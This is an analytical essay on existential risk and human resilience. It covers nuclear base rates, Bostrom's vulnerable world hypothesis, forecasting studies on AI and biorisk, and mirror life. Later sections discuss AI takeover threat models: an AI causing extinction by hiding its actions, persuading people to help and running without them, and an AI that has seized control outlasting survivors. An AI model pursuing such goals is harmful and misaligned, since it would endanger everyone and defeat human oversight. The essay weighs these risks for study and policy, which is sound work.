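Some of our closest relatives became extinct, and *Homo sapiens* probably contributed to some of those extinctions. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the concerned participants in FRI's study drew on facts like this to argue that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, such as large mammals on most continents. Blake, a sceptic, asked who had ever tried to drive cockroaches to extinction, and thought it would take a misanthropic leap of faith to expect humanity to hunt down every last one. But the people who killed off the large mammals weren't trying to exterminate them either. They hunted them for food, and the animals bred too slowly to replace their losses. Humans also breed slowly, although unlike mammoths they can understand what is happening to them and organise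 against it.

Another objection is that survivors can't observe their own extinction. Anyone who looks back on human history will find that humans survived, however dangerous that history was, so perhaps their survival is no evidence of safety. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this objection on the natural risks. If species like ours typically died out after 1,000 years but needed a million years on average to develop science, a few such species would still survive long enough to study their own past. But nearly all of those would have developed science unusually quickly, after about 1,000 years, so they wouldn't be looking back on 200,000 years of survival, as we are.

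In the simplest version of this model, the bias raises the limits by at most a factor of about two. It becomes serious only if science takes an almost fixed time, nearly 200,000 years, to develop. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find that implausible, partly because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, over 100,000 years before such behaviour was widespread in Europe.

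The objection is also weak against the nuclear record, because most nuclear wars would leave survivors to remember them. The record's main weakness is that it is short. If the chance of a global nuclear war had been 1% every year since 1945, the world would still have had a 44% chance of reaching 2026 without one. The same yearly risk would make a war more likely than not by 2100. At the modest confidence level used in the table above, 81 years without a global nuclear war rule out only yearly risks of about 2.8% or higher.

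Peace during the Cold War may also have depended more on luck than it seems. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) reports that researchers who gained access to secret archives after the Cold War found a disconcerting number of incidents that seem to have brought the world close to nuclear war. Scholars still disagree about how close it came. A near miss is evidence that prevention was weaker than the years of peace suggest, but also that some person or safeguard stopped the disaster in time, so sceptics and those worried about existential risk can both reasonably cite it.

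A technology that nobody has invented yet has no track record, so a sceptic has to argue from nuclear weapons or natural disasters. The strength of that argument depends on how closely the new technology resembles them.

### Easy nukes

Fortunately, nuclear weapons are difficult to make. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and producing either is slow and expensive. Bostrom imagines a world in which physicists in the 1930s discovered an easy way to make one, such as passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

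Governments would have no good way of stopping people. If they banned research in nuclear physics, students would wonder why and some would work it out, and people would hide glass and batteries from any attempt to confiscate them. Sooner or later someone would destroy a city, out of hatred, for ransom or to see what would happen. In Bostrom's optimistic scenario, people abandon the cities, give up electricity and glass, and live under strict surveillance. In his pessimistic one, society falls apart in civil wars fought with nuclear weapons.

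Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, but people can't put a ball back once it is out. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments can't reliably stop small groups from breaking the law in secret, countries can't reliably solve global problems together, and people have many different motives, with a few wanting to destroy civilisation.

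If any one of thousands of people could devastate the world, stopping 99% of them wouldn't be enough. Societies can survive ordinary threats without preventing every case. A city survives even if the police don't catch every murderer, and a country can recover from a bad epidemic.

It is a weaker challenge to the sceptics' belief that some people would survive. Bostrom counts either the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over ten years as devastation, and both are far short of extinction. In his pessimistic story about easy nukes, the wars may end once nobody is left who can put a bomb together. People would still remember how to make one, though, and the danger would return whenever civilisation began to recover. Under FRI's definition, that would count as an existential catastrophe only if it kept humanity tiny or extremely poor for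 a million years.

Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it's false. He also describes several ways out of the danger, including much better policing and global government, so a vulnerable world isn't necessarily doomed.

In a blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson questioned the claim that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, hacking or financial crashes. He had yet to see a data series showing such a trend for any of them. He also worried about basing policy on very unlikely, extreme scenarios, much as lawyers warn that bad cases make bad law.

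Hanson's challenge is fair, because anyone who says that destruction is getting easier should be able to show it. But a lack of past data is weaker evidence about a sudden discovery, since no upward trend would have appeared before someone found the trick with the glass and the metal. The panel's verdict wouldn't settle the question, because a technology could be able to kill everyone but be so hard to build that only a superpower could do it.

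### What makes a technology hard to survive

How likely a technology is to kill everyone may depend most on how many people are able to use it. The table is based on the assumption that each of them has a one-in-a-million chance of trying to cause a catastrophe each year, independently of the others.

| People able to use it | Chance that someone tries, per year | Over 65 years |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.65% |
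| 10,000 | 1% | 48% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | Almost 100% |

The one-in-a-million figure is invented, and many attempts would fail. But the danger in this example grows only because more people have the means, not because anyone becomes more violent, so a sceptic can't dismiss it by pointing out that hardly anyone wants to kill everybody.

Cost matters mainly because it limits how many people can use the technology. An expensive project also needs staff, suppliers and buildings, which make it easier to notice. The more damage a single use would do, the harder a technology can be to use and still be a threat. Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear bomb. But if the same team could make a biological weapon that killed billions after a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years.

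People could still limit the damage if they had enough warning. If a problem doubles every three days, people who react a month earlier face one about a thousand times smaller. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend detecting damage early and having plans ready in a form people could still use, such as paper plans for a power cut. The worst threats would spread widely before anyone noticed them, or move too fast for anyone to respond. An attack on a single critical point, such as a nuclear command system, can also do enormous damage in one step, leaving very few chances to intervene. But if people know where that point is, they can guard it in advance.

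Defence must also keep pace with attack. In Bostrom's terms, a vulnerability closes when people can afford protection that keeps the damage to an acceptable level. Such protection may never exist against nuclear explosions, so safety has depended on deterring countries from attacking. Deterrence is fragile too. If a new technology made missile submarines easy to track, as Bostrom imagines, whichever superpower struck first might escape relatively unharmed, and fear alone could push either into starting a war that neither wanted.

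Finally, a technology could be dangerous because its makers don't understand it. In 1954, American scientists expected a bomb test called Castle Bravo to release about 6 megatons of energy, and at most 8. It released 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one type of lithium would contribute nothing. Nine years earlier, Manhattan Project scientists had correctly calculated that the first nuclear explosion wouldn't set fire to the atmosphere. Bostrom thinks we were lucky that the mistake was in the Castle Bravo calculation and not in the earlier one.

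The nuclear record is therefore good evidence about technologies that only a few governments can build, that leave visible traces and that everyone knows to be deadly, but poor evidence about cheap technologies that work quickly or have effects their inventors didn't expect.

### The neglected defence

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take a position outside both camps. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think how fast people and organisations can change will limit the pace of that transformation more than AI's abilities will. They want a broad set of defences against AI's risks, including alignment. They call resilience "the most neglected component today" and say it must become central.

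Their argument about pace helps the sceptics, because if AI transforms the world slowly, people will have more time to notice what is going wrong. An AI might discover a new drug in a day, for example, but clinical trials would still take years. Kapoor and Narayanan had already made this kind of argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's 2025 paper *AI as Normal Technology*, which treats AI as a technology like electricity or the internet rather than as a separate species.

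But someone who wanted to release a poison wouldn't run clinical trials or wait for a regulator's approval. So the obstacles that delay AI's benefits may do much less to delay deliberate harm, unless the attacker needs factories, money or many other people's help.

The claim that resilience is neglected is more awkward for sceptics, some of whom describe resilience almost as a permanent fact about humanity, like living on every continent. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, much of it depends on work that people haven't done yet. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which is one reason they don't think aligning the models or keeping them out of the wrong hands will be enough. The sceptics in FRI's study were more hopeful about restraint. Their median estimate was a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, whether because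 of cost, a collective decision or something else, compared with the concerned group's median of 4%.

Neglect can make the risk cheaper to reduce, because the first improvements to a weak defence are often the cheapest. In the three-stage formula, halving any one of the numbers halves the probability of extinction. Cutting the chance of a catastrophe going global from 10% to 5%, for example, would do as much good as halving the chance of its starting. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that a large enough budget should usually be divided among all three defences. A sceptic who thinks that people will spend this money wisely has a reason for optimism, but that optimism depends as much on a forecast about politics as on human resilience.

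### More than a few last survivors

The sceptics and the concerned disagree about how terrible an AI disaster would be, and not only about whether a few islanders would survive it. Their forecasts of less extreme outcomes show this.

| Outcome caused by AI | Sceptics' median | Concerned median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 (at the start of the study) | 0.1% | 25% | 250 |
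| More than 60% of humanity dies within five years | 1% | 32% | 32 |
| Extinction, a halving of the population or a severe fall in well-being, by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 4.6 |

The two camps are much closer on the less extreme outcomes, so their dispute is partly about survivors. Dividing the first row by the second gives about 10% for the sceptics and 78% for the concerned. These figures only roughly indicate how likely each group thought a disaster on that scale was to wipe out humanity, because the medians may belong to different people and an existential catastrophe could also happen more slowly. But the groups' probabilities that AI would kill most people already differed by a factor of 32.

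If the sceptics kept their 1% but adopted the concerned group's 78%, their estimate of existential catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 0.78%. That is close to the 0.75% that the median sceptic expected to give if the panel predicted a lethal technology. The match may be a coincidence, since only seven sceptics' answers to that question counted, but it is about the change to expect if sceptics changed only their view on whether anyone would survive. Even if they became certain that nobody would survive, their estimate would rise only to 1%.

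The rest of the gap seems to come more from disagreement about AI killing everyone intentionally than about people using AI to do it. The concerned group's median forecast for intentional extinction by AI by 2100 was 12%, 600 times the sceptics' 0.02%. For an AI that kills everyone unintentionally, the medians were 3% and 0.01%. For people using AI to kill everyone, they were 0.5% and 0.03%, a difference of about 17 times. The sceptics thought this human misuse was the most likely of the three, while the concerned group thought it was by far the least likely.

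Riley, one of the concerned, thought an AI willing to kill 60% of humanity would very likely not care about sparing the other 40%. It might kill them for their land and energy, because they were fighting back, or as a side effect of building something enormous. A sceptic could agree with all of that and still put the risk at 1%, because Riley's argument starts from an AI that has already killed about five billion people. To give a much higher figure, the sceptic would have to believe that such an AI is likely to exist and that nobody would stop it before it killed that many.

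## Do AI and biology together weaken the case for resilience?

Of the ways AI could cause extinction, the sceptics in FRI's study thought the most likely was people using it to kill everyone. Biology is the usual example of how this might happen. A disease spreads by itself, so a small group could in principle do harm that once required an army. Doing this takes rare skills, but an AI that taught or replaced those skills would let more people do it.

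AI might also make survival harder, because an AI trying to kill everyone could pursue people who had escaped a disease. Sceptics' argument that killing everyone is hard depends mostly on such people surviving.

### From an epidemic to extinction

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 27 knew both biosecurity and laboratory work. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the main results.

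| Situation | Median expert's risk for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No assumption about AI | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a live virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The superforecasters also thought such abilities would raise the risk, by similar amounts. One kind of safeguard would have AI companies keep their most advanced models' inner workings private and stop users from tricking the models into giving forbidden help. The other would legally require companies that sell custom DNA to screen their customers and orders.

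Most participants didn't expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. But FRI and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

Taken literally, that forecast meant the median expert should then have moved to 1.5%. Later in 2025, FRI surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists about a slightly broader outcome that also included outbreaks causing $1 trillion of damage. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the group's median for 2028 was still 0.3%. The two groups weren't the same, and some people may not have heard about o3. Even so, forecasters had expected this result to multiply the risk by five, and it seems to have had little effect on estimates when it came. The sceptics' 0.75% for a verdict on lethal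 technology is the same kind of guess.

An epidemic that kills 100,000 people is also far from extinction. It would kill about one person in 80,000, and Covid-19 killed about seventy times as many by official counts. If the yearly risk of such an epidemic stayed at 1.5% from 2027 to 2100, the chance of at least one would be about 67%, compared with 20% at a yearly risk of 0.3%. If one in 10,000 of these epidemics killed everyone, the risk of extinction would be about 0.01% at the higher rate and 0.002% at the lower one.

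The one in 10,000 figure is invented to show how a sceptic could accept the whole fivefold rise and still think extinction extremely unlikely. Such a sceptic could still worry about disease. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that the median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament gave natural pathogens a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, slightly above the biorisk experts' 0.85%. The sceptic would have to reconsider if AI made the worst epidemics more severe as well as making epidemics more common.

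### How much AI helps in practice

A high score on a virology test doesn't show that an AI can help someone who has never worked in a laboratory. In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience for a randomised trial. They worked alone for eight weeks on harmless tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus. About half could use the internet but not AI, while the others could also use leading AI models without the usual safety filters.

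Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that four of the 77 people with AI completed the three main tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. But people with AI tended to get further before they failed. From the combined results for all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the true figure could plausibly be from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

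This was surprising because AI had done so well on tests. One of the trial's co-authors, writing for METR (2026), points out that o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialities. AI also helps novices solve written and computer-based problems. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to it raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

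Before the trial's results came out, the 77 people in FRI's later survey had tried to predict them.

| Share of novices completing the main tasks | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters' median | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Forecasters expected AI to pass the virology test later than it did, then overestimated how much it would help in a laboratory. The virologists made the largest errors, perhaps because experts forget how hard their work is for beginners. When Parry and colleagues told 65 of the forecasters about the result, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large outbreak, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. If a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, the median would be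 0.7%.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the trial participants' conversations with the AI models and found that the models had often given them wrong advice. The AI's mistakes were therefore part of the barrier in 2025, and that part is shrinking, because models from 2026 gave correct advice more often. This makes the trial less reassuring than if the novices had failed only for lack of practical skill, which is hard to learn from text. Only another trial could show whether better advice leads to more success in the lab. FRI's forecasters expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

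Novices may be the wrong people to study for extinction risk, though. No known disease has come close to killing everyone, so a sceptic should worry more about AI helping skilled teams to make something new. Anthropic treats its Mythos 5 model as able to help people make known biological or chemical weapons. The company judged that the model fell short of its threshold for new ones, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic later reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence and noted that the company had relied heavily on labour-intensive tests with people.

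Other evidence from 2026 suggests that AI still struggles with original biological work. The UK's AI Security Institute found that models had become better at answering biology questions but had trouble completing a design task from start to finish, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026). Experts consulted for NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) described recent progress in specialised biology models as refinement rather than a fundamental shift. These models did badly on cases very unlike their training data, and a new kind of weapon would probably be such a case.

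The safeguards that brought the experts' estimate down to 0.4% aren't all in place either. FRI's experts had assumed that screening of DNA orders would be compulsory. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used its Claude chatbot for research that could have supported biological weapons. Anthropic blocked them, but Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points out that no law required it to.

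### If biologists said it was possible

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked how sceptics would react to a warning from biologists, a question not included in FRI's 2023 study. They interviewed AI experts and superforecasters about events that would change their minds, and turned the answers into forecasting questions. Eight sceptical superforecasters who had taken part in the 2023 study then said how each event would affect their estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100.

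One question resolves "yes" if, by 2030, at least 60% of a panel of experts in virology and synthetic biology think that people will probably be able, within 70 years, to create a pathogen that could threaten human extinction. At least 30% must also think that making it would probably cost less than $5 million. The cost condition means the question covers how many people could afford the technology, which FRI's question about a superforecaster panel leaves out.

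On average, the superforecasters put the chance of a "yes" at 39%, and a "yes" would multiply their estimates of the risk of extinction by 1.9. Someone who held both averages would have to cut their estimate to about 42% of its present level after a "no", so it would be about 4.5 times as high after a "yes" as after a "no". The corresponding ratio for the superforecasters' verdict on lethal technology, based on the sceptics' medians, was about four.

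These sceptics would apparently take a warning from biologists about as seriously as one from their own peers, although they had mostly said that a change of mind among AI alignment researchers wouldn't affect them. Biologists may be more persuasive because they would be judging whether something is physically possible, which is closer to their training than whether an AI will want to kill people. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the question did well partly because it leaves out motives, which people disagree about. The superforecasters agreed more about the value of this question than about that of any other due to resolve by 2030.

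The superforecasters' average estimate of the risk of extinction was 0.25%, so doubling it would give only 0.5%. The study was also very small.

Five concerned experts answered the same question. They put the chance of the panel's warning at 25%, and on average the warning would *lower* their estimates by about a fifth. With so few people, this may be noise. But it could also make sense, because they were forecasting extinction caused by AI, and a cheap lethal pathogen could wipe out humanity first without AI being involved.

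In 2024, seven of the superforecasters considered combinations of events. In one, the biologists gave their warning, and by 2050 AI had also killed more than a million people without anyone intending it. A panel of experts then concluded that the world's response had not noticeably reduced the risk of similar disasters. The superforecasters gave this combination a 2.8% chance, and it would raise their average estimate of extinction from 0.94% to 6.2%. (They had started higher than 0.25% because two of them had roughly quadrupled their estimates since 2023.)

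Most of that rise probably comes from the disaster and the failed response. These sceptics expect people to learn from catastrophes, so seeing people fail to learn would alarm them much more than hearing that a pathogen was possible.

### Could an AI reach everyone?

In 2025, three researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, tested the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are "too adaptable, too plentiful and too dispersed". Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team asked only whether an AI could cause human extinction, not whether it would try.

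They looked at nuclear war, disease and climate change. They thought some people would probably survive, and might rebuild, even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. Ordinary climate change wouldn't kill everyone either, though a vast, deliberate industrial effort could in principle make the planet uninhabitable.

The team thought disease could plausibly cause human extinction, but the main obstacle was that some people would survive. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. The team thought engineered diseases could probably be even deadlier. But people would isolate themselves once they understood the danger, and the AI would have to reach them too.

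Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would fail unless it had all of the following:

- the goal of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide its actions for long enough
- the ability to keep going without people to support it.

The sceptics' belief in slow change helps them most with the last requirement. An AI that still depends on people to run power stations and repair machines couldn't keep running if it killed them all, and it may take decades to automate everything it needs. Human terrorists would have even more trouble with survivors, because they would need to protect themselves from the disease and then search the whole world for anyone else who had escaped it.

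The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, replied that an AI that had taken control wouldn't need to hurry. Humans would probably never regain control, so the AI would have "billions of years" to carry out its plans. A community on a remote island might outlast an epidemic but would have no lasting protection from an AI that ruled everywhere else.

That is a good answer to anyone who relies on geography alone. But it applies only after an AI has taken control, which many sceptics doubt will happen. The two sides therefore disagree less about islands than it seems. Survivors have a good chance if people keep control of AI, but being hard to find won't help them for long if that control is lost for good.

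The RAND team also chose three known dangers, so its results can't rule out a threat from a technology that hardly anyone has considered. In December 2024, a group of scientists warned about one such technology.

### The warning about mirror life

Many of life's molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right glove. All known life uses the same forms, with right-handed DNA and left-handed proteins. Mirror bacteria, which nobody can make yet, would be artificial organisms built entirely from the opposite forms.

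In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (2024), Adamala, Agashe and colleagues argued that nobody should create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. Immune systems recognise bacteria partly by the shapes of their molecules, so they might not work properly against mirror bacteria. Many of the viruses and other predators that keep bacteria in check might fail too. The 38 authors couldn't rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of all plant and animal species, including humans. They thought drugs and resistant crops would be very unlikely to stop the spread, because people couldn't deploy them throughout the natural world.

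They didn't forecast human extinction, and they stressed that their analysis was uncertain. But the remote survivors that sceptics most often point to would be much less safe from bacteria that lived permanently in the environment, because the bacteria could keep infecting people and might also attack the plants and animals that survivors needed for food. In similar advice to the US government, RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) calls countermeasures and resilience "constrained contingencies", meaning limited fallbacks in case prevention fails.

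The warning is good evidence partly because most of its authors began as sceptics about the danger, and some had the long-term goal of creating mirror bacteria. Kevin Esvelt, one of them, wrote that he had never "more desperately wanted to be wrong".

It also changed at least one outside sceptic's mind. *The Inverted Bacteria That Experts Think Might Kill Everyone* quotes David Manheim, who went from "effectively zero risk" to a probability in the high single digits or just above 10%. That is a far bigger change than most of FRI's sceptics expected to make in response to anything. But Manheim had reviewed a specific biological argument, while FRI's sceptics were imagining a panel's forecast. The post also reports that detailed criticism of the warning was hard to find. That may be because the argument is strong, but few scientists have a reason to spend months defending a technology that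 nobody is now trying to build.

Researchers responded quickly. In Think Global Health, two of the authors wrote that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. After a meeting in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers joined them in saying nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly showed it would be safe. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, several American funders said they wouldn't pay for such work, while the UK's main public research funder only added the subject to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

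A sceptic can fairly call this resilience, because scientists noticed a danger at least a decade before anyone could create it, and people who had wanted to build the technology gave it up. Anyone who assumed that researchers always go ahead with dangerous work should be slightly more confident that prevention can work.

But this was an easy case. Few scientists were working towards mirror bacteria, and the authors thought the benefits were limited because other methods could produce the same useful molecules. AI is much harder to give up. Vermeer rejects a halt to AI development because people care so much about its benefits.

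The restraint also has to last. The authors expect that people could create mirror bacteria within 10 to 30 years, and faster progress in biology, perhaps with AI's help, might shorten that time. According to BBC Science Focus, the UN's scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that the ability to develop mirror life "is growing". The authors say that scientists' self-restraint isn't enough, because it would be hard to stop a sufficiently motivated person from using the technology once it was feasible.

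The mirror life episode therefore suggests that people can see a danger coming, but it weakens the case that some of them would survive it. Sceptics who put the risk of extinction at 0.1% because people respond to warnings can cite it in support, but those who rely on people on islands surviving should be more worried than before.

### What a sceptic should concede

The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen by 2100 at 0.01%. If AI made attacks and accidents five times as common but no deadlier, that risk would rise to about 0.05%. (Some of them may already have allowed for AI, in which case the rise should be smaller.) The risk would reach 1% only if each event also became twenty times as likely to kill everyone.

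The trial with novices has very little bearing on that twentyfold rise. If the next trial finds that AI makes novices much more successful, a sceptic should expect more epidemics but needn't think extinction much more likely. By the same reasoning, the disappointing results of 2025 were no reason to stop worrying about extinction. Evidence that AI can help experts invent new pathogens, or keep itself running without people, would matter far more.

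People who are more worried can reply that one sufficiently capable AI could overcome all these barriers by teaching beginners, helping experts with original work and operating without human support. They can also point to how quickly AI passed the virology test. Sceptics have a reasonable answer for now, because the laboratory trial showed how large the gap between test scores and practical success can be, and FRI's experts thought safeguards would remove most of the added risk of an epidemic.

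Mirror life is harder for sceptics to answer, because it could threaten survivors even without an AI to pursue them. Suppose a sceptic gives a 2% chance that somebody will release an organism against which distance offers no protection by 2100, and a 10% chance that it would then kill everyone. The combined risk is 0.2%, twenty times the superforecasters' 0.01% for all engineered pathogens. To match their figure while keeping the 10%, the sceptic must put the chance of a release at one in a thousand. If the estimate that the means could exist within 10 to 30 years is right, that confidence must depend almost entirely on nobody making such an organism for the rest of the century.
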